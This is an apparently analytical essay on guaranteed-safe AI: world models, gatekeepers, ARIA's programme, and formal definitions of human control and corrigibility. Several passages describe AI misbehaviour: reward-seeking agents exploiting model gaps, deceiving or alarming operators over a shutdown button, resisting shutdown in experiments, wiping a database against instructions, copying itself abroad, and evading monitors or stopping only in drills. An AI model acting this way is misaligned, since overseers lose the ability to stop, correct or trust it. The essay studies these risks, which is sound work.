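The invariant for the water tank described earlier was easy to find because "at most 100 litres" was both the goal and the condition that each step preserved. Usually the invariant has to include more than the goal. Suppose one power line, rated at 100 megawatts (MW), supplies a town, and an AI agent decides how much power the town's electric cars may draw. PSAL Oxford's *ARIA SAGEflex* describes a real project with a much larger version of this job, coordinating cars, heat pumps and batteries across Britain.

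Once a minute the agent reads the load on the line, *L*, and orders a change in charging. The chargers are slow, so each order takes effect a minute late. Call the order already on its way *q*, the new order *r*, and the change in all the town's other demand *w*. The world model is:

next *L* = *L* + *q* + *w*, with *w* between −3 and 3

next *q* = *r*

The proof has three steps.

1. Choose a set of safe states. The obvious choice, *L* ≤ 100, fails. If the load is 100 and an order for 5 more is on its way, the load can reach 108 a minute later, and the agent can do nothing about it. A smaller set works: *L* ≤ 100 and *L* + *q* ≤ 97.
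2. Show that the system starts inside the set. If the engineers switch the agent on when the load is 80 and no order is pending, it does.
3. Show that no allowed action leads out of the set. Allow only orders with *r* ≤ 94 − (*L* + *q*). The next load is *L* + *q* + *w*, which is at most 97 + 3 = 100. The next load plus the next pending order is *L* + *q* + *w* + *r*, which is at most 94 + 3 = 97. Both conditions hold again, so they hold in every later minute too.

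The engineers should also check that the agent always has an allowed action. It does, because *L* + *q* never exceeds 97, so an order to cut 3 MW always satisfies the rule.

This argument holds however the agent picks its orders. The agent could be a neural network far too large for any proof tool, as long as a few lines of ordinary code block each order that breaks the rule and send a 3 MW cut instead. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds research on guaranteed safe AI, calls such a check a gatekeeper. A gatekeeper avoids most of the difficulty of proving things about large networks, but the guarantee then depends entirely on the accuracy of the world model.

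For systems that change continuously, engineers often describe the safe set with a barrier function, a quantity that is positive inside the set and that no allowed action can push below zero. A related quantity, called a Lyapunov function, keeps falling until the system settles, which proves that the system returns to normal after a disturbance. Both functions are hard to find but much easier to check. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 thesis of ARIA's programme of the same name, proposes training neural networks to find them where people cannot write them by hand.

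### What the model leaves out

The power line proof is valid, and the line can still overload.

| What the model assumes | An event that would make it false |
|---|---|
| Other demand rises by at most 3 MW a minute | A neighbouring line fails and its load shifts onto this one |
| Every order takes effect a minute later | The chargers lose their internet connection |
| The meter reads *L* correctly | Somebody hacks the meter |
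| There are always 3 MW of charging left to cut | Few drivers have plugged in their cars |
| The line can carry 100 MW | In a heatwave it can safely carry less |

Engineers can allow for some of these events by widening the model. If other demand may jump by 20 MW, the same argument works with *L* + *q* ≤ 80 and *r* ≤ 60 − (*L* + *q*). But the agent must then keep about a fifth of the line idle and always have 20 MW of charging that it can cut. Grid operators already pay for this kind of caution. AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Prevent Blackouts* says that Britain's National Grid spends over £3 billion a year balancing supply and demand. It explains that operators everywhere keep wide margins because they don't know in detail how close they are to a blackout.

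Widening the modelled environment helps only with events that somebody has thought of. An assumption about the environment can also be false. In the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, which METR investigated, the agents were supposed to be isolated but were not.

A guarantee can carry over to the real world when the model is modest and the sensors work. *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (2026) tested a wheeled robot that used a large neural network to navigate indoors. A separate safety module, the shield, could override the network. The researchers had certified the shield as safe on 77% of its possible inputs. In 18 real runs with the shield on, the robot finished its task 61% of the time and never hit anything. With the shield off, it finished just as often, but its collision rate was 28%.

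That is encouraging, though a robot that crashes in up to about 15% of runs could also complete 18 without a collision. The paper's guarantee also depends on properly calibrated safety sensors. *Embodied Foundation Models at the Edge* (2026), a survey of AI in robots and other machines, attaches a similar condition to barrier functions in general. It adds that such safeguards become less reliable in the same unfamiliar conditions as the AI they guard, which is when people would need them most.

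### Six levels of world model

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety each kind would provide if it worked.

| Level | World model |
|---|---|
| 0 | None; the assumptions are implicit in the training data and the software |
| 1 | A trained simulator whose workings nobody can read |
| 2 | A machine-learned source of cause-and-effect models, tested by whether it gives enough weight to models that scientists have written |
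| 3 | Cause-and-effect models that human experts have fully audited |
| 4 | Models with a proof that they are sound simplifications of the laws of physics |
| 5 | None; the specification has to hold in every possible world |

Level 1 models look much more realistic than they used to, but a realistic video of a power line doesn't help prove that the line won't overload. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026) compares learned world models, which can generate realistic video of a scene, with traditional simulators. It cites a study in which only 58–60% of people could tell the real thing from a learned model's output, when guessing would give 50%. But it lists the lack of formal guarantees as one of the learned models' recurring limitations, and obeying physical laws as one of the abilities they most lack.

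Levels 2 and 3 replace the unreadable simulator with something that people can inspect. One way is to have a language model write the world model as a program, as in *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (2026). The paper points out that people can check whether a readable program is coherent, whereas with a neural network they have to infer it. But a coherent program can still describe the real environment inaccurately, and Dalrymple and colleagues expect accuracy to be one of the main difficulties with programs that AI writes.

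They put models hand-built by engineers, such as those for aircraft controllers, at level 4 or 5. That seems generous for the model of the power line. Its 3 MW limit would come from records of past demand, and no law of physics prevents a town from exceeding it if everyone switches on their kettles at once.

Level 5 includes some of the most modest statements, although it sounds the most ambitious. If the computer calculates correctly, "This network's output never exceeds 10" is true in every possible world, because it describes only the network. The output bounds and robustness properties that researchers can prove today are mostly of this kind, so they cover a network's outputs but not the effects of those outputs.

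### Starting from the laws of physics

The boldest proposal is at level 4. In 2023 Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, who later co-wrote the position paper with Dalrymple, proposed building machines whose safety follows from the laws of physics. Physics is incomplete, but its gaps concern conditions that AI systems don't encounter, such as those where gravity and quantum effects both matter. A specification can require that the system never enter such conditions.

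The proposal works in layers because nobody could calculate the behaviour of a data centre atom by atom. Engineers would use physics to prove that a simple component, such as a sensor or a memory chip, meets its specification. They would then use that specification, without the physics, to prove things about larger components. Such a simplification is sound if it includes everything the real object can do, even if it also includes things the object never does.

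It makes sense to extend verification to the hardware, because attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the physics of the chips, for example by reading one row of memory so often that bits flip in the row beside it. Tegmark and Omohundro's simplest components would include a protocol guaranteed to reveal failure or tampering, and some sensors would erase their secret keys if anyone opened them.

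This might work for chips and sensors, because engineers can choose designs that are easy to analyse. It is much less promising for the surroundings in which an AI system acts, which nobody designed to be easy to analyse. Even a perfect physics engine would not be enough. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that whether a molecule is toxic depends on what human cells contain, which researchers have to measure because they cannot deduce it from the equations of physics.

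### People as a range of behaviours

Any world model for a general-purpose AI system has to include people, and people are hard to predict. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone could write a model of human behaviour that is both readable and highly accurate, since such a model would amount to a general artificial intelligence. They propose a nondeterministic model instead, which lists the things a person might do without assigning them probabilities, and the proof must hold for all of them.

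The model of the power line already uses this method. It allows every pattern of demand that changes by 3 MW a minute or less, and the proof covers them all, so nobody has to predict when people will use electricity. Engineers can also combine models of different strictness, such as a strict model of the sensors and a looser one of the public.

It works for the kettles because a householder can affect the line in only one way, and a number can limit the effect. A person who reads a chatbot's answer could do almost anything next. A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a defence of the research programme, asked how anyone would construct a sound model of human psychology that errs on the side of including too much. A model that lets people do anything at all would meet that description, but no chatbot would pass, because the modelled operator might type in a dangerous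 command whether or not the chatbot had suggested it.

A useful model has to exclude some human behaviour, and each exclusion is a claim about people that might be wrong. The claim is safest where rules and equipment limit what people can do, as when a control room accepts only five commands. It is weakest for an AI system that is good at persuasion, because it might persuade people to do what the model excluded.

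### How a small error rate adds up

No world model is perfect, so it would help to know how much an imperfect one weakens a proof. Dalrymple and colleagues offer a simple formula. Suppose that engineers have proved a system safe in the model for *n* steps, and that the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. Then the system will be safe in the real world for all *n* steps with probability at least

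(1 − ε)^*n*.

Each factor of 1 − ε is the chance that the model gets through one more step. If a step is one minute, as on the power line, the formula gives these guarantees:

| ε | 10,000 steps (about a week) | 1,000,000 steps (almost two years) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 37% | practically 0 |
| 1 in a million | 99% | 37% |
| 1 in 100 million | 99.99% | 99% |

An environment model that fails once in a million steps supports a strong guarantee for a week and a weak one for two years. To keep the guarantee at 99% for a million steps, the model's failure rate per step has to be about 10^−8. An agent that acts once a second takes a million steps in 12 days, and a thousand such agents together take a million steps in 17 minutes.

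These percentages are minimums because a model error doesn't always cause an accident. For example, demand might jump by 4 MW when the line has plenty of room. If only one model error in a hundred caused an overload, an ε of one in a million would give about a 99% chance of no overload over a million steps.

ε is hard to know. To be 95% confident that it is below 10^−8, engineers would have to watch about 300 million steps without seeing an error, which would take 570 years at one step a minute. They could instead watch a thousand towns for seven months, provided that the towns were alike and that nothing important changed afterwards. In an example of such a change from Dalrymple and colleagues, a self-driving car covers a million miles safely, but other drivers then get used to such cars and drive more aggressively around them.

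The formula also requires ε to limit the chance of an error at each step *given that the model has been right so far*. Limiting each step's overall chance of error is not enough. Suppose a software fault will occur in the grid exactly once in the next million minutes, at a random moment. The chance that it occurs in any particular minute is one in a million, which suggests an ε of 10^−6. With that ε, the formula gives a 37% chance of no fault in the whole million minutes, but the true chance is zero.

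### An AI that looks for the gaps

A more serious problem arises when the system inside the model is an AI that searches for good results. The figure for ε depends on which situations come up, and the AI's choices affect which ones do.

If the model is wrong in one situation out of a million, an agent that wanders at random will meet that situation about once in a million steps. An agent rewarded for charging as many cars as possible may meet it far more often. If one meter reads too low whenever a certain street is busy, the gatekeeper classes orders that use that street as safe. Those orders charge more cars, so training favours them. If the agent then ends up in the faulty situation once in every hundred steps, the guarantee falls to 37% after 100 steps and to less than 0.01% after 1,000. This can happen without any intent to cause harm, because an agent that is good at finding reward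 tends to find the places where the model wrongly permits something.

Dalrymple and colleagues accept part of this. They advise developers to assume that powerful AI will create unprecedented situations simply by being in use. The formula remains true if ε limits the error rate for whatever the AI might choose to do. But nobody can estimate that limit by watching a different, less capable system, and past records are the poorest guide to the AI that worries a rival most. A proof checker cannot check ε either, because it is not part of the proof, so the inspecting state would have to judge it for itself.

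### Has the problem only moved?

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* names a 2024 essay by Andrew Dickson and a 2024 talk by Zac Hatfield-Dodds as the two most substantive criticisms.

Hatfield-Dodds likes formal methods and maintains Hypothesis, a software-testing tool with about a million users. In *Formal Verification is Overrated* (2024), he argues that a proof relative to a world model mostly moves the safety problem, because someone still has to show that the model matches reality closely enough. He would rather people spent the time asking directly what could go wrong and why.

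Dickson made a similar point with the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers had used a formal tool to show that bugs in the lander's software would not make it fail. They proved nothing about the landing itself, and by one analysis software accounts for only about a fifth of the risk on Mars missions. Self-driving cars also come with no proof that they won't crash, despite the money and lives at stake. Dickson concluded that the best anyone can expect is guarantees about rough approximations of the physical world over short periods.

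Dalrymple and colleagues had already replied to the general form of this objection, arguing that every safety method relies on beliefs about the world that might be false, and that a world model only makes them explicit. If nobody can build a model good enough to show that a system is safe, presumably nobody can ensure its safety by other means.

The reply works against anyone who thinks testing avoids the problem, because testers also assume that future conditions will resemble the test. It also matters between states, because an inspecting state can dispute an assumption only if it is written down. It doesn't fully answer Hatfield-Dodds, who was claiming something about where effort does the most good, not that another method gives guarantees. Where effort does the most good depends on the case. For the power line, the model was two lines long, and writing it exposed five doubtful assumptions.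 For a chatbot with web access, the list of assumptions might be too long for anyone to audit.

Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI able to carry out complicated dangerous plans reliably must be working in a world predictable enough to model. This argument seems weaker, because a proof has to cover every plan the system might try, while an attacker needs only one that works. The AI's own knowledge of the world may also be stored in a network that nobody can read.

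Critics sometimes overstate their case too. Dickson took supporters to be promising failure rates of 0%. Martinez Suñe objected that the position paper lets a specification include probabilities of harm and requires only that the risk be quantifiable. The paper's definition supports him. But that risk is still calculated relative to a world model, so even this weaker guarantee depends on ε.

### Which DNA is dangerous?

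For example, machines that make DNA to order are useful in medicine, but someone could use one to make a virus. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest an AI that checks, for each requested sequence, that the risk of harmful uses stays below a conservative bound.

Hatfield-Dodds said that Tegmark and Omohundro's version of the idea would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Biologists don't know what all the DNA in the human body does, and he estimated that about 40% of its RNA, a related molecule, is also unknown. Dickson argued that to predict precisely what a new virus does, researchers would have to simulate it inside a whole human body for years. He said the most advanced simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. The simulation would also need measurements to start from. When scientists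 at Google mapped about a millionth of a human brain, the data filled 1.4 petabytes.

Supporters answer that a proof needs only a conservative bound, even if it rejects some harmless sequences. Elsewhere in the same paper, Dalrymple and colleagues propose machines that provably cannot make *certain* pathogens, and proving this takes hardly any biology. The specification could list known dangerous sequences and require the machine to refuse anything too similar to one of them. Ordinary software verification can handle that requirement because it only involves comparing strings of letters.

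The supporters are right that a proof can cover a list of pathogens, but the critics are right that such a proof doesn't meet the broader goal in the paper's own example, which covers any substance that could harm human health. A machine proved to refuse every listed pathogen could still make a new one, and a customer could order harmless-looking fragments from several machines and join them together. A stricter rule could permit only sequences that biologists know to be harmless, but much research depends on making sequences that nobody has studied. Between these extremes, any claim that an unfamiliar sequence carries little risk rests on biological knowledge that doesn't yet exist.

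Dickson also predicted that AI would help much more with proofs than with models. The evidence since then supports him. AI has written millions of lines of proof in the past year, but there has been no comparable increase in trustworthy models of the human body.

### Watching for a failing model

Dalrymple and colleagues also propose checking the model while the system runs. On the power line, a monitor could compare each minute's change in demand with the 3 MW limit. If demand jumps by 8 MW, the model is wrong, and the monitor hands control to a simple backup that stops all charging. A backup is necessary because simply switching a system off can be dangerous, as with a self-driving car on a motorway.

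One commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* thought that monitoring was an excellent idea but "entirely pointless if you believed that we had a guarantee". This is a fair criticism of the word "guarantee" but not of the method, because the proof shows that the line is safe if the assumptions hold, and the monitor checks whether they still do. The proof also makes monitoring easier by providing a short list of things to watch.

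The more important limit is that a monitor may detect a failure too late. A power line takes a while to overheat, so detecting a surge within a minute may be quick enough, but once an AI system has copied itself to a computer abroad, no backup can undo that. Monitors can also miss failures. A hacked meter that always shows a normal load will not trigger an alarm, and a capable AI may learn which actions the monitor doesn't detect.

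A related proposal is to approve a system for a limited period and then require a new proof. With an ε of one in a million, each weekly approval carries a 99% guarantee. Over a hundred consecutive weeks, the guarantee falls to 37%, the same as it would be without the weekly renewals. The pauses help only if people use them to find and correct errors in the model of the environment.

### What Safeguarded AI has delivered

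Britain has funded a large practical test of these ideas through ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme, which began in 2024 under Dalrymple with £59 million. The programme aimed to show AI controlling systems such as power grids and supply chains under mathematical guarantees, and so to build a consensus that powerful AI should act only through gatekeepers.

The programme has since changed direction. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, an interview published in November 2025, Dalrymple explained why it had dropped a planned £18 million project to develop specialised AI for the task. He said general-purpose models had improved faster than he expected and would probably acquire the necessary skills anyway. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the agency then cancelled the second phase of its work on physical applications and moved its focus to cybersecurity. Nora Ammann replaced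 Dalrymple, who stayed on as an adviser. In her thesis of May 2026, she moved the £18 million to software tools for modelling and proof, and judged that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely.

The results so far are mostly groundwork. ARIA's *Funded projects* page lists several theory projects as closed and others as active. Together they are meant to produce a long definition of languages for writing world models, specifications and certificates. A supply-chain team interviewed more than 80 people in the pharmaceutical industry and built mathematical models of how medicines reach patients.

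The grid project has produced a method for coordinating large numbers of devices and has shown that AI data centres could help steady the grid by adjusting their power use. It also aimed to connect such methods to a gatekeeper, but the published list of outputs doesn't include that step. There is demand for safety guarantees. ZERO Institute's *SAGEflex* page, also from Oxford, says grid operators have not adopted AI of this kind because it lacks them. ARIA has not reported a gatekeeper in regular use on a grid or anywhere else.

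ARIA's stated reasons for the change concern the speed of AI progress rather than any failure to model the physical world, so none of this proves the critics right. But because of the change, the programme did not run the experiment that would have tested their objections, and it moved towards work that they support. Hatfield-Dodds said in his talk that he broadly favours using AI to write verified software, though not as a substitute for other safety work.

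ARIA's current *Safeguarded AI* page invites teams to build security software with machine-checked proofs under clearly stated assumptions, while a separate team attacks the results. HACMS, an American military research programme, is a precedent. Ammann recounts that its verified components, including the seL4 kernel, withstood sustained attacks on real systems, one of them a helicopter with people on board. Software is a good place to start because much of a program's environment is other machines, whose designers wrote down how they are supposed to behave.

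## Can "under human control" be written down as something to prove?

Nobody has yet written down what "under human control" requires of an AI in the way that designers can write down how a processor or a messaging system is supposed to behave. Several official and expert bodies have defined its opposite, loss of control, but their definitions differ in ways that would change what a declaring state had to prove.

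### What counts as losing control

The International AI Safety Report, a scientific review chaired by Yoshua Bengio, has one of the stricter definitions of loss of control. Its 2025 edition required AI systems to be operating outside anyone's control with "no clear path to regaining control". Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* that this did not settle whether the definition covers cases where people could regain control, but only at enormous cost. The 2026 edition seems to include those cases. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, summarises the new definition as at least one system operating beyond anyone's control, where regaining control can be expensive or even impossible.

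The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) describes loss of control much more broadly, as "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", and the loss need not last. Stix and colleagues argue that some products already fit this description. For example, a coding agent wiped a company's production database after its user had told it not to change anything. The user could not reliably direct the agent but easily regained control of it, so the Safety Report's definition would not cover the episode. Bengio also chaired one of the Code's working groups, so the difference does not come from a lack of contact between the two groups of drafters.

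China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 came out in September 2025. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) calls the body that released it the country's most influential on AI standards. According to China Daily (2025), the new version adds a principle on trustworthy use and preventing loss of control. Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, said the core aim had moved from preventing risks to keeping the technology under human control. That aim applies to the technology as a whole rather than to one model.

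A bill from US Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal is even broader. Read literally, it covers any AI system that operates beyond the scope its designers intended, which would include a cooking chatbot that answers a tax question.

None of these definitions specifies how quickly control must be lost. Most writing on the subject describes dramatic events. Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works and found 40 loss-of-control scenarios, of which only 12 were concrete enough to estimate the economic damage. Four of the 12 end in human extinction. Stix and colleagues left out the gradual loss of human influence over society because it was too uncertain to analyze in this way.

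The definitions also leave unclear whether people have lost control when they could stop a machine but do not. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes an accident at a station near Boston in February 2026. A man's clothing caught in an escalator and tightened around his throat. For more than twenty minutes, riders walked past him and a marked stop button without pressing it. He died ten days later. Under the EU's wording, which concerns ability, the riders had control of the escalator throughout.

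Governments could be just as passive about an AI system that runs the water supply or earns a tenth of the country's income, so a proof that its stop button works doesn't show that anyone will press it.

### A deadline for stopping

The simplest candidate for a formal statement is a deadline:

if an authorised stop command arrives at time *t*, the system sends no command to anything else after time *t* + *d*.

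Engineers could probably prove this for many systems without analysing the neural network. As Perez explains, a model asked to send an email only produces a request, and an ordinary program with access to the account sends it. That program can close the account or cut the connection regardless of what the model produces. The proof is therefore about conventional software, where AI is already making proofs much easier to produce. It assumes that the hardware works, that the command arrives, and that the engineers have correctly listed everything that belongs to "the system".

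A system can meet the deadline every time while people lose control of what it has started.

| What happens | Why the system still meets the deadline |
|---|---|
| The AI has copied itself to another company's servers | The copy is not part of the listed system |
| It has already sent instructions to other services | It sent them before the command arrived |
| It has shut down a country's desalination plants | It stops on time, but the plants take days to restart |
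| It has convinced its operators that all is well | Nobody sends a stop command |

Engineers could widen the definition of "the system" to include every copy of the AI and every other agent it creates. But a proof would then need a model of all the computers a copy might reach.

Choosing *d* is also hard. Perez gives the example of a financial agent that sells a whole portfolio faster than its owner can read the confirmations, so even a few seconds would be too long. In a chemical plant, an abrupt halt can release heat and pressure that the running process was containing, so a very short *d* could cause an accident. A control claim about thousands of systems would need many different deadlines, each with its own definition of a safe halt.

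### An agent with no reason to resist

A different approach is to design an AI that has no incentive to avoid being stopped. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, call an AI system corrigible if it cooperates when its makers try to correct it. They looked for a utility function, a formula for scoring outcomes, that would make an agent

1. shut down when someone presses its button,
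2. not try to prevent the press,
3. not try to cause the press,
4. build other agents only if they obey the button too, and
5. otherwise do its normal job.

Conditions 2 and 3 are in tension. Suppose an agent's work is worth 10 points if nobody presses the button, and shutting down after a press is worth *c* points. The chance of a press is 50%. The agent can cut that to 10% by deceiving its programmers, but its work is then worth only 9 points. Honesty is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5*c*, and deception is worth 0.9 × 9 + 0.1*c*, so the agent does better by deceiving them if *c* is below 7.75. Now suppose the agent can instead raise the chance of a press to 90% by alarming its programmers, which also reduces its work to 9 points. Alarming them is worth 0.1 × 9 + 0.9*c*, which is more than honesty if *c* is above 10.25. Soares and colleagues proved that this happens generally: the agent has a reason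 to protect itself if the reward for shutting down is too small, and to frighten people into pressing the button if it is too large.

Setting *c* to 10 removes both incentives here, but it makes the agent only indifferent to the button. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, note that such an agent has no incentive to maintain equipment used only to shut it down, or to avoid building other agents that disobey. Soares and colleagues found no formula that met all five conditions.

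### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) found a more positive result by giving a robot the goal of doing whatever is good for a person but leaving it uncertain about exactly what that is. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to allow it or switch the robot off.

Suppose the robot estimates that its action has a 70% chance of gaining the person 6 points and a 30% chance of losing them 10. Acting at once is worth 0.7 × 6 − 0.3 × 10 = 1.2 points on average. If the robot waits, a person who always chooses correctly will block the action when it is bad, so waiting is worth 0.7 × 6 = 4.2. The theorem is that waiting for a perfectly rational person is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot gives some probability to both a good and a bad outcome.

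The proof requires a rational person and a robot that is uncertain whether its action is good. If the person chooses wrongly half the time, waiting is worth only 0.6 points, and the robot does better to act without permission. A robot that is certain its action is good has a reason to bypass anyone who might make a mistake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues don't think this is always bad, since a toddler riding alone in a self-driving car shouldn't be shown an off switch. But a rival state would want to know who decides which adults the AI may bypass.

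Even a perfectly rational person is not enough if the machine knows something the person does not. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, give an example in which an assistant has a piece of code that will delete some files. Only the person knows which version of the operating system is running, and only the assistant knows which version the code suits. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

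| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks first, the pair can average at most 1 point. If it runs the version 1.0 code without asking and asks only about the version 2.0 code, the average rises to 1.75. So an assistant that serves the person as well as possible will sometimes act without asking. Garber and colleagues also show that giving the person more information can make the assistant ask less often. This matters for a control claim because the AI systems that worry a rival are those that know far more than their operators.

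### A theorem about provably corrigible agents

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, avoids the problem by ranking the agent's goals. In order of priority, they are to wait for approval, keep the off switch working, tell the truth, avoid irreversible effects and do the task. Each goal has a weight, and the weights are far enough apart that no gain on the task can outweigh waiting. Nayebi proves that, for a single decision, an agent maximising the weighted sum of these goals always waits.

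A second theorem covers many decisions in a row and allows for small errors in learning the goals, but its conditions are very demanding. Every safety margin must exceed 2*B*γ/(1 − γ), where *B* is the largest score available in one step and the discount factor γ is how much a reward one step ahead counts compared with a reward now. The smallest margin is below the fourth weight, and *B* is more than four times that weight, so the requirement can be met only if γ is less than 1/9. An agent that plans a week's work has to value later results much more than that. With γ so low, the upper limit on the chance of a violation also grows more than ninefold with every extra step.

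Nayebi usefully includes gradual loss of control, which most of these models ignore. A "control meter" runs from 0, when people have full control, to 1, when they have none. If the agent breaks none of its safety rules over *T* steps, the chance that the meter ever passes λ is at most exp(−λ²/(2*T*)). For λ = 0.9, that limit is 67% after one step, 96% after ten and 99.96% after a thousand. The theorem is correct, but limits this high would hardly reassure a rival. The formula allows the meter to jump across its whole range in a single step, and a model with smaller jumps would give a lower limit.

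An agent can also satisfy a strong definition of corrigibility while people lose control in another way. Carey and Everitt set three conditions: the agent shuts down when told to, the person always asks for shutdown when it would be the better choice, and shutting down never leaves the person worse off than a neutral baseline. They prove that such an agent benefits the person on average, but concede that it might cure cancer while manipulating the person into giving it more computing power. The person would have no reason to stop it, because the cure and the manipulation together would still leave them better off. A neighbouring state might see a system acquiring resources by manipulating the only people able to switch it off.

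### Do real systems resist?

All these theorems assume that the agent maximises a known formula. A trained language model has no known formula of this kind, so engineers would have to show that the theorem applies to it. Nayebi suggests signals that engineers could measure in a language model, such as the probability it gives to a token that means "stop". The theorem does not show whether such signals stay accurate in unfamiliar situations, so this would have to be tested empirically.

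The experiments so far support different readings. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) reports that the three most capable models, all from 2025, avoided shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. An instruction to allow the shutdown cut this to 2% or less in two of them, but only to 72% in the third, Grok 4. When researchers at Google DeepMind told three leading models exactly how to shut themselves down, the models no longer resisted.

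Thorstad concludes that the evidence falls far short of showing that future systems would resist shutdown in a catastrophe, and that unclear instructions explain much of that evidence. The theoretical argument also has gaps, since an agent that cares about human welfare, among other things, has a strong reason not to continue towards a catastrophe. Thorstad compares such agents to a dog that wants to eat something disgusting but drops it when asked.

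In the same experiment, most models became more likely to resist when the instruction moved to the system prompt, which holds standing orders that rank above a user's messages. Perez draws a different lesson from this, that an instruction is only one of the things that influence a model's behavior, so stopping the model must depend on controls it cannot alter.

Thorstad is probably right that these results don't predict a catastrophe. But to support a control claim, a declaring state has to give a positive reason to believe that its systems will stop, and the lack of strong evidence that they would resist is not enough.

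### A path to "off", and a way to force it

Formal logic can express the difference between a system that might stop and one that people can stop. Suppose that each minute while an AI is running, people press stop or don't, and the AI complies or delays.

| People | AI | A minute later |
|---|---|---|
| Don't press | Either | Running |
| Press | Complies | Off |
| Press | Delays | Running |

Once the AI is off, it stays off. A declaring state might offer a proof of this statement in temporal logic, the branch of logic that deals with what happens over time:

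AG EF off

A means "on every path the system could take", G means "at every moment", E means "on some path from there", and F means "now or at some later moment". Together they mean that, whatever has happened so far, the system could still end up off. This is true in the model because people might press in the next minute and the AI might comply.

The inspecting state would want something stronger:

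AG ⟨⟨people⟩⟩ F off

The double brackets come from alternating-time logic, which treats the parties as players in a game. ⟨⟨people⟩⟩ means "people can choose moves that guarantee what follows, whatever the other players do". This statement is false in the model because the AI can delay every time people press, even if they press every minute for a century.

The statements differ in who picks the AI's moves. EF off is true if any combination of moves leads to "off", including cooperative moves by the AI, so it amounts to ⟨⟨people, AI⟩⟩ F off. A proof checker would rightly accept a certificate for AG EF off even if the AI had ignored every stop command. Someone who read this certificate as "it is always possible to turn the system off" would not notice anything wrong.

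A small change to the machine makes the stronger statement true. Suppose a separate circuit counts the delays and cuts the power at the first press after the third delay. People can then press every minute and be sure that the AI is off by the fourth press. The proof takes four lines, and its only assumption about the AI is that it cannot tamper with the circuit.

Even the stronger statement can be true when people have lost control. Suppose only one of two switches works, the AI has chosen which, and flipping the wrong one disables both. Whichever switch works, people have a winning strategy, which is to flip that one. The statement is therefore true, because the standard form of the logic assumes that players know the state of the game. But people who don't know which switch works can only guess. Other versions of the logic account for what each player knows, and a useful certificate would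 need one of them.

F also has no deadline, so a system certain to stop in the year 2300 would satisfy it. Adding a time limit to F solves this. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) relies on a definition with a similar weakness. It allows an agent to resist for a while, and even to influence the decision to shut it down, as long as it shuts down later.

Using the word "people" also assumes that they act as a team. Perez observes that a developer, the company using the system and a cloud provider may each be able to stop part of it, but none can stop all of it. Then ⟨⟨developer, user, cloud provider⟩⟩ F off is true, but the same statement is false for each of them alone. If the cloud provider is in another country or refuses to cooperate, the team's guarantee gives little assurance.

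### Limits on impact

Instead of proving that people can stop a system, engineers could try to prove that it never changes very much. Nayebi includes a penalty of this kind, which can be turned into a limit. List *k* things that matter, such as the water supply or the working of the off switch, and score each from 0 to 1. Then require of every action that

(1/*k*) × the sum of |score after the action − score after doing nothing| ≤ *b*.

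The statement assumes that the list is right and that someone can predict the scores, which requires an accurate world model. In Nayebi's version, the scores are the agent's own expectations, so an action the agent wrongly believes to be harmless counts as harmless.

A limit on the average can still allow a disaster. With 100 items on the list, an action that completely destroys one and leaves the rest alone scores 0.01, which is within a limit of 0.02. Nayebi protects the off switch with a separate rule, but other items would need their own rules too.

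Small changes can also add up. A thousand actions that each shift one item by 0.001 can take it from 1 to 0, even though each action is far below the limit. Perez describes an everyday case, in which an assistant drifts beyond its task one reasonable step at a time. Engineers could limit the total change instead, but a useful system would eventually reach that limit, and a thousand copies would each have a separate limit.

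"Doing nothing" is also an awkward baseline. If an AI runs the water supply, doing nothing might cut off a city, so almost anything it does will have a large measured impact. Anything missing from the list is also unprotected, and few engineers would think to include how often ministers change their minds after talking to the AI.

### Specifications as stand-ins

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats specification and verification as separate tasks, and progress on proofs helps only with verification. A deadline, a corrigible formula, a forcing strategy and an impact limit are all measurable proxies for the control people want.

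Dalrymple and colleagues rank specifications from weakest to strongest, as they do world models. The lowest level is no specification at all. Higher levels include goals that a neural network has learned from human judgements, and specifications that people can read and audit. The top level is a specification that captures everything people might want in every context. The statements in this section are easy to read but cover very little. A specification near the top would cover the control claim, but nobody knows how to write one.

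A proxy can work well until something searches hard for ways to satisfy it. Soares and colleagues describe an experiment in which a program evolved designs for an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. One of the winning designs was in effect a radio that picked up the signal of nearby computers. It met the specification because nobody had thought to require the circuit to generate the signal itself.

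The same thing could happen with control. Suppose developers hold regular stop drills and train an AI to stop within five seconds. An AI that always stops scores 100%, and so does one that stops only in drills. If the second gets slightly more work done because it ignores real interruptions, training favours it.

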